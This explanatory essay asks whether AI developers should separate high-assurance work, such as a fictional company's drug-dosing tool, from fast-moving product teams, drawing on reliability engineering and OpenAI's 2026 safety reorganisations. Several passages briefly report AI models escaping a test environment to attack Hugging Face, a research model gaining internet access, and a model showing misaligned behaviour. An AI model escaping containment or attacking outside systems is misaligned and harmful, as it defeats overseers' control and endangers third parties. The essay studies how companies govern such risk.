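# Should AI developers keep high-assurance work apart from their product teams?

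## What would be separated, and from what

High-assurance work is the building or running of a system whose failure could kill people or do grave harm, so its makers must show with evidence that it is safe enough before anyone uses it. Examples include flight controls and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Companies that develop large AI models have now moved into this kind of work for hospitals, armed forces and others while still selling chatbots to the public, often using the same model for both. The question is whether the high-assurance work should have its own part of the company, separate from teams that the company rewards for shipping quickly, and if so, how separate it needs to be.

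### A chatbot company and a hospital

Suppose Calder, a fictional company, sells a popular chatbot, and a hospital asks it to supply the same technology for drug dosing. The software would read a patient's weight, kidney function and current medicines, then propose a dose to the doctor or pharmacist who prescribes. It would be built on Calder's base model, the large general-purpose AI model from which the company makes its products. The chatbot is made by a product team, which managers judge mainly by how fast it ships features and how many people use or buy them. A wrong quantity in a chatbot's cake recipe wastes someone's afternoon, and the team can ship a correction the following week, but a misplaced decimal point in the dosing tool could give a patient ten times the intended dose.

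Real companies are already near this position. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced a set of hospital products, with Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering among the early customers, and said GPT-5.2 models powered all of them. It also offered GPT-5.2 to outside software developers. By September, according to OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), hospitals could link ChatGPT to Epic, an electronic patient records system, and clinicians could ask it about changes in a patient's medication. In the company's own test, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. OpenAI lists medication review among those uses, but not dosing. Roughly one response in 110 was therefore not rated safe, which may be tolerable in a chart summary that a clinician will read anyway, but a hospital would want much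 more assurance before using the same model for dosing.

The customer's name does not settle which work counts as high-assurance. More than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT, by the count in OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and some of them presumably ask how much of a medicine to take. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at what the software does and for whom. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, software that advises clinicians escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions:

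- It does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result.
- It gives a health professional recommendations and leaves the judgement to that professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA counts an insulin-dose calculator for diabetic patients as a device, because its user is not a clinician and the decision is urgent. Calder's tool may well not count as a device if it shows an unhurried pharmacist several options with the guideline supporting each. It is almost certainly a device if it issues a single urgent instruction in intensive care, even with the same base model in the same hospital.

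To satisfy a careful hospital, Calder would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". For Calder, that might mean adult inpatients, a fixed list of drugs, and a ward where a pharmacist checks every order. If the hospital also wanted the tool in its children's clinic, Calder would have to make most of the argument again.

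Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, against the AI companies' own usage, that safety in the engineering sense has no "general" form. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design, and nobody certifies vehicles in general. They also object to the order in which some AI companies proceed. In their view, society should first decide how much risk is tolerable, through elected representatives and regulators, with engineers only supplying estimates of the risk. The resulting limit can be a cap on how often a safety function may fail when the system needs it. The loosest of four standard levels allows it to fail between 1% and 10% of those times, and the strictest less than 0.01%. Only then do engineers build the case that the system meets its limit. They read Google DeepMind as using the safety case to set the target,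 when the case is supposed to show that the system meets a target already set.

Developers have to start gathering this kind of evidence early. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells them to begin managing clinical risk at the earliest stage of development. Calder cannot fully do that, since it trained its base model before the hospital contacted it. The guidance describes the work as legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker present duty, under which health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, though later versions will probably carry a duty to comply. The review came about partly because software makers have moved from designing a system in one pass to revising it continuously in short cycles. Short cycles suit a chatbot, but in a dosing tool each new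 version can invalidate the tests on the last one.

A reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's pay, promotion and priorities. Release authority is the power to decide whether a system may go into use. A Calder engineer might find that the tool overdoses patients on dialysis, when her reporting line runs up to the executive in charge of the chatbot. He has promised investors a hospital launch by spring, and he holds release authority as well as power over her promotion.

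OpenAI partly divides these roles. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Most companies have documented less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. These scores measure what companies have documented, so actual practice may be somewhat better.

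### Five things a company can separate

If Calder's directors decide to "separate" the hospital work, they could mean the people who review it, the people who build and run it, the legal entity, the model and its computing systems, or the owner. They can change any one of these without changing most of the others.

The smallest change is to separate only the reviewers. Calder gives the testing of the dosing tool to employees or outsiders who did not build it and do not report to anyone who did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Some proposals would create licensed verification bodies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*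 (2026) observes that current plans for these bodies focus on catastrophic model-level risks, and argues that they should also be able to assess applications in context. This matters to the hospital because a reviewer who clears the base model may never have seen the dosing screen. Under all of these arrangements, the builders, the model and the budget stay shared, and usually so does the authority to approve a release.

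Calder could instead put the people who build and run the tool in a separate unit with its own management, procedures and targets. Its engineers would no longer answer to the chatbot's managers, and the company would judge them on something other than growth. The company would have to choose that measure carefully. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned at a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) that a reward for being accident-free can give people a reason not to report accidents. The unit would still share a chief executive, shareholders and a base model with the rest of Calder. An update to the base model would also change the dosing tool unless someone had arranged otherwise.

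A separate legal entity would be a subsidiary, say Calder Health, with its own directors, accounts and contracts. The hospital could sue it, and a regulator could license it. But the parent would own the shares and appoint the directors, and the same engineers could still do the work on the same servers.

A developer can separate the model and its computing systems to different degrees. At the least, Calder freezes a copy of the base model for the hospital, runs it on machines that the consumer service cannot reach, and changes it only after new tests. At the most, it trains another model from scratch. Adapting a model for medicine falls between the two. OpenAI describes its hospital models as built for healthcare, and more than 260 physicians have reviewed outputs to guide the models' training. A frozen or adapted copy still carries much of what the original learned, including its faults.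 All of these options can leave the staff, the managers and the authority to approve releases unchanged.

Under separate ownership, Calder sells the hospital business or declines to enter it, and a company with other shareholders supplies the tool. Calder's chief executive then has no say over the tool's release. But that company may still license Calder's base model, and it would probably know less about how Calder trained the model than a unit inside Calder would. Its own investors also want sales.

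### Safety research teams are a different matter

AI companies have also set up teams to study the general safety of their models, for instance whether a model might deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Such a team can do excellent work without being responsible for any particular dose on a hospital ward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organizes the company's controls by stage, from research through internal use to outside deployment. Even if Calder adopted all of these controls, it would still need to give the hospital a safety case.

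The history of these teams is evidence of what a boundary inside an AI company can withstand. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under one vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denied it and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, people outside the company could not readily tell whether one of its best-known safety teams still existed. A hospital that relied on an internal boundary at Calder would have the same difficulty.

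### Four positions and where they part

Calder's directors could get four kinds of advice:

- Put the dosing tool in a separate unit, so that the people responsible for it work to different targets and at a different pace.
- Build safety into every team, so that the engineers who know the model best also answer for the harm it does.
- Keep the builders together, and give independent reviewers inside the company the standing to stop a release.
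- Use a separate model or a separate owner, because no line inside one company will hold while both sides share those.

Much of the disagreement is about whether separation protects standards. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes an industry that has for years treated safety measures as a hindrance to getting models to market. If that attitude spreads through daily contact and shared deadlines, moving the dosing staff away from the chatbot staff should weaken it. But separation could also lower standards on the chatbot team, which may conclude that patients are someone else's job even though the public will keep asking the chatbot about their medication.

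Separation also means that some knowledge is lost, and the positions differ on how much. The people who trained Calder's model may know that it is unreliable when it converts units, and a separate unit may hear of this late or never. Reports of near misses on the ward also have to get from that unit back to the people who trained the model. Working closely together does not solve the problem by itself. Melissa Valentine of Stanford University told the National Academies workshop about data scientists who worked closely with users but had little authority in their wider team and had to compromise on practices they thought important.

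Shared incentives are the rewards and pressures, such as revenue, deadlines, a common budget and a single chief executive, that act on both sides of an internal boundary. After a bad quarter, Calder's chief executive can cut the hospital unit's testing time or replace its head without abolishing the unit. People who favour separate units or internal reviewers have to believe that some rule or opposing pressure would stop this, which those who want a separate owner doubt.

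The remaining dispute is over whether separation achieves much when both sides use the same model. A flaw from training affects both the chatbot and the dosing tool, whoever manages them. Sabotage can also affect both. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the lack of separation between commercial and military models gives attackers new ways to alter data and model parameters. A defender of the shared model can reply that millions of chatbot users expose faults that no hospital pilot would find, though it is doubtful that many of those would be dosing faults. Most consumers do not know the right dose, so they cannot spot a wrong one, and ordinary chatbot conversations probably rarely involve the patients who worry the hospital most, such as premature babies or people on dialysis.

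## The case for a separate unit

The argument for giving Calder's hospital work a unit of its own has four steps:

1. A chatbot and a dosing tool need different speeds, different attitudes to failure and different staff.
2. One working culture cannot hold both.
3. When a company tries to combine them, the habits of the larger and more profitable business win.
4. So the hospital work needs its own managers, procedures and targets.

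There is good evidence that high-assurance work differs from product work. The case for a separate unit depends most on the claim that the bigger business wins when the two compete, and there is much less evidence for that.

### How much testing a dosing tool needs

A chatbot team can release a feature and correct it later, but doing that with a dosing tool is too dangerous. Drawing on long experience with systems such as flight controls, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a company cannot get from everyday reliability to critical reliability by trying harder with its usual methods. Critical systems typically require confidence that is orders of magnitude higher, and reaching it takes a different approach to engineering.

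Let p be the probability that the tool proposes a dangerous dose on any one use. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them in a row produce no dangerous dose is (1 − p)^n. Calder wants a run so long that a tool with failure rate p would get through it by luck only 5% of the time, so it sets

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3 and, for small p, the bottom is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. After a clean run of that length, Calder can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons the same rule in reverse. After n operations without a particular complication, where n is more than 30, a surgeon's true rate of that complication may still be as high as 3/n.

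For a failure rate p of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials and the rule gives 30,000. This rate is the threshold for the strictest of the four standard levels for safety functions. The table below is based on the assumptions that a pharmacist takes five minutes to check each proposed dose and that Calder updates its base model every month.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Checking time | Trials a year if every update needs a fresh run |
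|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours | 3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | 36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 360,000 |

Every one of those trials has to pass. If one fails and Calder doesn't change the tool, Calder needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

The last column assumes that an update voids the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini explain why it might in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Even an attempted repair can introduce a new fault that makes the software worse by any amount, so confidence can be regained only after the repaired software has run for a long time without failing. At 1 in 10,000, checking the test doses for monthly updates would take about fifteen pharmacists working full time.

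Retesting also lets some bad versions through. Suppose each of twelve monthly versions has a failure rate right at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes this accumulation in AI agents that carry out statistical tests. It also cites a case in which replacing one Claude model with another raised an agent's rate of false findings from 8.2% to 78%, against a target of 10%. The replacement was a smaller model, so an ordinary upgrade would probably do less damage, but Calder could not know that without testing.

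The 3/p rule rests on assumptions that are hard to meet on a ward. The trials have to be independent, and a thousand lightly reworded versions of the same patient count for little more than one trial. Somebody has to recognise a wrong dose when it appears. The test cases also have to match real use, because the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. If one test patient in a thousand is on dialysis, a run of 30,000 includes about 30 dialysis patients. Under the same rule, 30 clean results rule out only failure rates above roughly 10% for that group.

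Testing alone becomes impractical when failure rates must be much lower. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Aircraft makers overcome this problem partly because they understand how their software works. Nobody yet understands a large AI model that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing one from the outside gives very low confidence. They suggest surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can verify, such as a "guard" that checks each output. Calder's guard might block any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight.

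Designs like this weaken the claim that every update invalidates the evidence. Sun and colleagues show that if every run of an agent must end in one of a fixed set of calculations, a developer can validate the whole set once and then change the model without new simulations. Where retesting is necessary, comparing the new version with a trusted reference on the same cases can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. Their method uses simulated data with known right answers, which suits textbook dosing but probably not patients about whom two specialists would disagree. Still, a tool could keep up with a fairly fast update schedule if its model only chose among approved formulas, but not if the model generated the dose itself.

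So the arithmetic supports a slower release schedule and a separate testing budget for the dosing tool, along with a right to refuse updates. It does not show who should employ the fifteen pharmacists. Calder could put them in the chatbot division if its head would not interfere with their work.

### What careful engineering offers

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) describes the understanding that lets engineers rely on more than testing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked until 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. These engineers knew exactly what each device had to do and what temperatures, vibrations and radiation it had to survive. They modeled how it would behave and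 compared test measurements with the models' predictions, because a mismatch could expose a problem that nobody had thought of. The probe's instrument worked the first time, although nobody could rehearse its flight.

Byrnes doubts that anyone can apply this discipline directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for instance, found and run an innovative company by itself. Such a system would be valuable because nobody could specify its actions in advance. He still thinks the discipline is the bare minimum, because an AGI has to behave well the first time it gets a chance to entrench its own power. He admits he does not know how to meet that minimum.

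A dosing tool is a much easier case, because Calder can list the drugs, the patients and the acceptable doses. A commenter on the post similarly suggested that engineers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail completely in cold rain. Calder's tool could fail in the same way in the children's clinic.

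The engineering also depends on people. Byrnes's list includes staff who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and an organisation that analyses its faults and near misses. He thinks AI companies lack the capability, culture and time to do such work on AGI, and generally don't even want to. A supporter of a separate unit would take this as a reason to build that culture in a smaller group.

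### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that ran dangerous and complicated operations with remarkably few disasters. They started with US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Roberts, one of the project's founders, recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that these organisations could not easily learn by trial and error because they feared they would not survive the first error. They also had to perform well, so a carrier could not avoid accidents by never launching aircraft.

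The book *Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, drew five principles from this research:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat a near miss as evidence that something is wrong, even if no one came to harm.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** They distrust convenient labels. At Calder, three overdoses on three wards might not all be "user error".
- **Sensitivity to operations.** They watch what is happening on the deck or the ward now, and do not assume that it matches the plan.
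- **Commitment to resilience.** They keep people and resources in reserve, and train to contain errors that get through.
- **Deference to expertise.** In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, found that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations without first asking a superior. The Navy did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and often publicly congratulated those who were right. A young engineer at Calder who stopped the chatbot's weekly release over a doubtful result could not count on the same treatment.

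The carrier is an awkward example for advocates of a separate unit, though, because the sailor who can stop the launch belongs to the crew that is trying to launch. Safety is part of the front-line work, and people who want safety in every team recommend something similar. Rochlin and colleagues also credit constant rotation between ships and jobs with spreading lessons through the fleet and preventing complacency. A unit that kept its specialists apart for years would lose some of those benefits.

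Roberts points out that all three of the original cases were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily resemble the whole. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran one of them, Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded at San Bruno, California, which she lists among failures to operate reliably. This suggests that a careful unit can survive inside a less careful parent, but also that its habits do not necessarily spread.

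### Whether one culture can hold both

Aircraft carriers are weak evidence against the claim that one culture cannot combine speed and caution. Their crews launch and recover aircraft at very short intervals, under pressure to do it faster, and rarely have a disaster, but they change their methods slowly. Rochlin and colleagues saw operators of sophisticated radar systems logging data with grease pencils, and found that crews altered a proven procedure only after some unit had shown in the field that the change was an improvement. A chatbot team keeps changing the product itself, so we can learn little from carriers about whether engineers can rewrite a system every week and still treat each change as a possible hazard.

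Byrnes's former employer is perhaps a closer comparison. He did early design work there on dozens of odd ideas, while other engineers at the same firm built missile guidance systems. He does not describe how the firm divided the two kinds of work, but different people seem to have done each.

Roberts acknowledges a more basic weakness in the research. In most studies, researchers choose organisations they already consider reliable, or think ought to be. If ordinary companies also hold frequent training and listen to their experts, those habits cannot explain the difference in reliability. The five principles are plausible, but this kind of study cannot show that a company without them will fail, or that a chatbot company could not adopt them.

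Adopting the practices of high-reliability organisations would take time. In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (Arnold, 2022), Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, describes a hospital group that reported reducing serious safety events to zero over nine years. Arnold was sceptical of the figure, but later treated nine years as a rough lower limit on how long such a change takes. Hospitals also learn of their mistakes much sooner than AI researchers do. Arnold concludes that AI companies have to build this culture deliberately, well before they need it, with the chief executive's backing and as one of their top three priorities.

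If changing a whole company takes eight or nine years, a new unit of forty people is attractive because its head can choose everyone in it. But a small, selected unit can still become unreliable, even one as separate from everyone else as a submarine's crew. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes how the US submarine Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours, when crew members did not question their commanding officer's actions even though their job descriptions required it.

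### Whether the bigger business wins

Suppose Calder has 800 people on the chatbot and 40 on the dosing tool. They share an office, a promotion committee and a quarterly meeting at which the company celebrates new users. An engineer who spends six weeks on a conversion error has nothing to show at that meeting, and after a year or two she may leave or start skipping the tedious checks. The argument for separation depends on this mechanism, which is plausible.

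The direct evidence for a separate unit is slight. According to a summary of *Managing the Unexpected* that Arnold reproduces, if only one person cares about these principles, the dominant culture will "swamp" their good intentions. But forty people with their own manager are in a stronger position than one reformer. Arnold also says that the book recommends changes to a company's culture without reporting that anyone had tried them successfully.

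A separate unit should weaken the influence the bigger business has through a shared office and promotion committee, because the dosing engineers would answer to someone who rewards the six weeks. It helps much less if the bigger business wins because it brings in the money. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose preparation period the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. The crew's culture was intact, and they were openly unhappy with their own performance, but they did not control the budget. Calder's hospital unit would be in the same position unless the directors guaranteed its testing money in advance.

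Separation may also fail to reduce the larger danger. Arnold worries that a team can work out a slow and careful plan for powerful AI while the company's product teams, who never accepted it, continue as before. Calder's chatbot team could likewise keep answering the public's questions about medication as it does now.

### Who has proposed it

None of these writers proposes a separate unit for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want different methods, and they note that critical systems require varying degrees of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. That supports independent reviewers at least as well as a separate unit. Byrnes describes the engineering and thinks AI companies are poorly prepared for it, while Arnold wants the whole company to change. The Berkeley researchers described aircraft carriers and power plants rather than AI companies.

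Companies have gone further, as Google did when it set up a subsidiary for public-sector customers, though a firm can have commercial reasons for doing so. Some management scholars recommend separate units for "ambidextrous" organisations, which run both an established business and an exploratory one. They usually want to protect the new venture from the old business's caution, whereas Calder's directors would use the separation to protect cautious work from fast-moving work.

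## The case for building safety into every team

A separate hospital unit at Calder, however careful, would inherit a model that other people had already designed. Those who want safety built into every team think this defeats the unit's purpose, because early design choices largely determine how safe a system will be, and a separate group sees those choices too late to change them. They also think the group's existence gives everyone else an excuse to stop worrying about safety.

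### Choices made before the hospital calls

The people training Calder's base model make thousands of small decisions. Suppose one engineer writes a filter to remove repetitive text from the training data, and it also removes most of the dosing tables in drug leaflets. Another tells the people who rate the model's answers to prefer short ones, so the model learns to propose a dose without first asking about the patient's kidneys. Neither engineer is thinking about hospitals, and either could have changed the decision in an afternoon. When the hospital unit notices the wrong doses a year later, it has to either ask for a new training run, which the chatbot's managers will not want to pay for, or build a safeguard against a fault whose cause it doesn't know.

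A safety engineer on the training team could have objected to the filter the week her colleague wrote it. For similar reasons, NHS England advises managing clinical risk from the earliest stage of development.

The claim about everyone else's carelessness is easier to test with some algebra. Say Calder's engineers create h hazards in each version, and a separate group finds and fixes a share c of them, so h(1 − c) reach users. If the group's existence makes the engineers careless enough to create k times as many hazards, kh(1 − c) get through. Calder would then be better off without the group whenever

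k > 1/(1 − c)

A safety group that catches 60% of hazards does net harm if its colleagues become careless enough to create more than 2.5 times as many. A group that catches 90% would do net harm only if they created more than ten times as many, which is hard to believe. So this part of the argument applies mainly to weak safety groups, including those that see a model too late to fix the hazards they find.

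Building safety into every team also cannot mean holding every feature to the same standard of proof. No chatbot team will run 30,000 clean trials for a cake recipe. And even if all 840 people at Calder share responsibility for the dosing tool, somebody still has to sign its safety case. The view is more convincing about who should take part in designing the model than about who should approve the result.

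### OpenAI's July reorganisation

OpenAI has endorsed a version of this view for years. In a May 2024 safety update, it said that it believed in integrating safety measures into development "from the outset" and that its safety work had always happened across the company. In July 2026, it changed its reporting lines to match this approach.

Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, took over as interim head under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

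Chen explained the change to Wired by saying that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, which is almost exactly the argument from early involvement. In the memo, he also wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened, and that coordinating safety had become harder than ever. A company could respond to these pressures by bringing safety staff in sooner, or by making it harder for them to delay anything. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* considered whether OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to ship faster, and found no direct evidence that it was.

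The July merger may have changed less than it seemed to. Stan pointed out that it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. If Heidecke's teams already had little independence from research, comparing them before and after the merger is a poor test of integration.

In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and said that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. The company evidently knew about the problem and released the model anyway. Supporters of early involvement would expect this outcome if safety staff first see a model when it is nearly finished, though it isn't clear from the announcement how early OpenAI found the problem.

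### The dispute over the Preparedness team

That summer OpenAI also disclosed that models had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree about much of what happened. Constantin notes that nobody disputes that senior researchers now each take one area, such as cybersecurity or biological risk. In its statement, OpenAI lists a third area, AI self-improvement, and says that these researchers all report to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget first repeated the Financial Times report, then apologised for inaccuracies. It believed the only change to the team was that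 Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed it.

The dispute is over whether the leads still form a team. OpenAI says they do, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The difference is partly about wording, but it could matter in practice. Suppose a model is fairly good at both hacking and biology, and neither skill alone worries the researcher responsible for it. Someone still has to ask whether the model could hack a laboratory that makes DNA to order. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain might have it, if she has the time and staff.

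The company again gave mixed reasons. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. According to Engadget's account of the Financial Times report, OpenAI described the changes as streamlining before going public. Both motives could be real, but only Brockman's is a reason to expect safer models.

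The post of head of preparedness had been unstable before that. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that an earlier head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post to become an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare applications. Supporters of integration might welcome the move because it brought someone who knew about catastrophic risk into a product team. But it also illustrates how easily a company can lose the person whose main job was to worry about that risk.

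### Who can say no

An engineer can be involved early and still have no power to refuse. Suppose Calder puts a safety engineer on its training team from the first week. She gets the filter changed and persuades the raters to reward questions about kidney function. In the eighth month she finds that the model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, and that fixing it would make Calder miss its spring launch. Her manager is responsible for both the model and the launch, and he decides her promotion. She also helped build the model she is judging, so she may be slow to see its faults even if nobody pressures her. The data scientists whom Melissa Valentine described to the National Academies workshop were in a similar position, close to the work but without enough authority.

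If OpenAI's July reporting lines still hold, a specialist who wants to stop a release reports to Jain, who reports to Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. Glaese may be the best person to receive a warning, since she can order changes to the model. But because she is responsible for both research and safety, she can also weigh one against the other without anyone else hearing the argument. OpenAI's advisory group, board committee and outside assessors provide some check on this, though they depend partly on what the safety teams tell them. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the advisory group in 2025, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

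Defenders of integration can reply that companies ignore isolated safety teams anyway. A team that arrives two weeks before launch with a list of faults, and doesn't know the model well enough to suggest fixes, is easy to overrule. After a few such launches, managers see the team as an obstacle and stop inviting it to meetings, so it remains formally independent but nobody acts on its judgement.

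The Hugging Face attack offers this reply some support. By both accounts, the Preparedness team still existed when the attack happened. Brockman later wrote on his blog that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Estimating such capabilities was close to the centre of the team's work. But Brockman was describing a wrong estimate, not a correct warning that managers ignored. Closer contact with developers, who know what a model can do before the formal tests begin, might have improved the estimate, but it might also have made the estimators share the developers' confidence.

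People can be involved early and still have the power to refuse, as the junior sailors on the aircraft carriers did, but the Navy had to grant that power explicitly. Calder could do the same for its safety engineer, who would not gain that power, or independence from the model division, just by moving her desk next to the developers. It could give her the right to stop a training run or a release, and have someone outside the division set her pay.

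### Robinson's resignation

On October 3, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had therefore seen the end of the launch process more often than most of his colleagues.

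Robinson objected to OpenAI's culture and pace. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "thrived by trial and error", a method that "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as the systems become more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working people who could not take enough care while the company rushed from launch to launch. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

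OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends the method he criticises. It holds that laboratory experiments are not enough, and that assessing systems before and after release gives the company a better understanding of their hazards. This is reasonable for faults that do little harm before they are corrected, but the developers of a dosing tool would learn about some faults only after patients were injured.

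Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that a company spokesperson responded to Robinson by listing tighter security in research and testing systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That last commitment relates to Robinson's complaint about pace. The other measures could all be worthwhile without changing the rush from one launch to the next.

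In the passages these outlets quote, Robinson does not blame the July merger. His criticism also doesn't clearly favour a separate unit, since the slow planning he wants would have to reach every team. His call for layers of backup poses more of a problem for OpenAI's version of integration. Layers help only if they can fail separately, and one bad decision can defeat both the developers' care and the safety staff's checks when the two groups share a manager and a deadline.

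### What would count as evidence

If Chen is right about integration, safety staff should find hazards earlier. OpenAI could publish the stage at which it found each serious hazard, for models built before and after July 2026. It could also publish how many releases it changed, delayed or cancelled because of safety findings, and how often a manager overruled the people who raised them. The statements from Chen that Zeff quotes include no such figures, and neither does OpenAI's response to Robinson in Constantin's report.

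A jump in reported hazards might mean that integrated staff were finding more of them, or that the new models were more dangerous. The share of releases that safety staff changed would be a more useful measure than the yearly count, because faster releases would raise the count even if safety staff had no more influence than before.

The one publicly known cancelled launch came in the week of Robinson's resignation, when OpenAI shelved the release of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. This is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI could still block a release after the merger, at a real commercial cost. It is much weaker evidence that safety staff were involved early, since a separate group testing a finished model could have produced the same result, and early involvement is meant to reduce the number of models that fail at the end. The company's pause in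 training its most capable models, from September 20 to October 1, has the same limitation as evidence. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

Calder could run a better test. It could train a small model it never intends to release and plant twenty known faults in the data and the rating instructions. It would then record when safety engineers on the training team find each fault, and when a separate group that sees only the finished model does. If the embedded engineers found fifteen in the first month and the separate group found six at the end, the argument for involving safety engineers early would look strong. Calder would learn little about independence, because reporting a planted fault doesn't put anyone's bonus at risk.

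## The case for independent reviewers inside one company

A real fault, unlike a planted one, can make Calder miss its spring launch, and the engineer who finds it may work for the executive who promised that launch. One solution is to have the dosing tool reviewed by people who report to someone else. The people who build it could still share an office and a manager with the chatbot staff.

Using independent reviewers inside one company is cheaper than setting up a separate unit, and it keeps the dosing engineers close to the people who know the base model. But it is hard to find reviewers who understand the work well and don't depend on the people doing it.

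### The three lines model

Large companies often divide the checking of risk among separate internal groups. The most widely used version is the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which Schuett (2023) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The "lines" are three roles: operating teams, risk and compliance staff, and internal audit. Most listed companies have adopted the model, and it is especially popular in finance.

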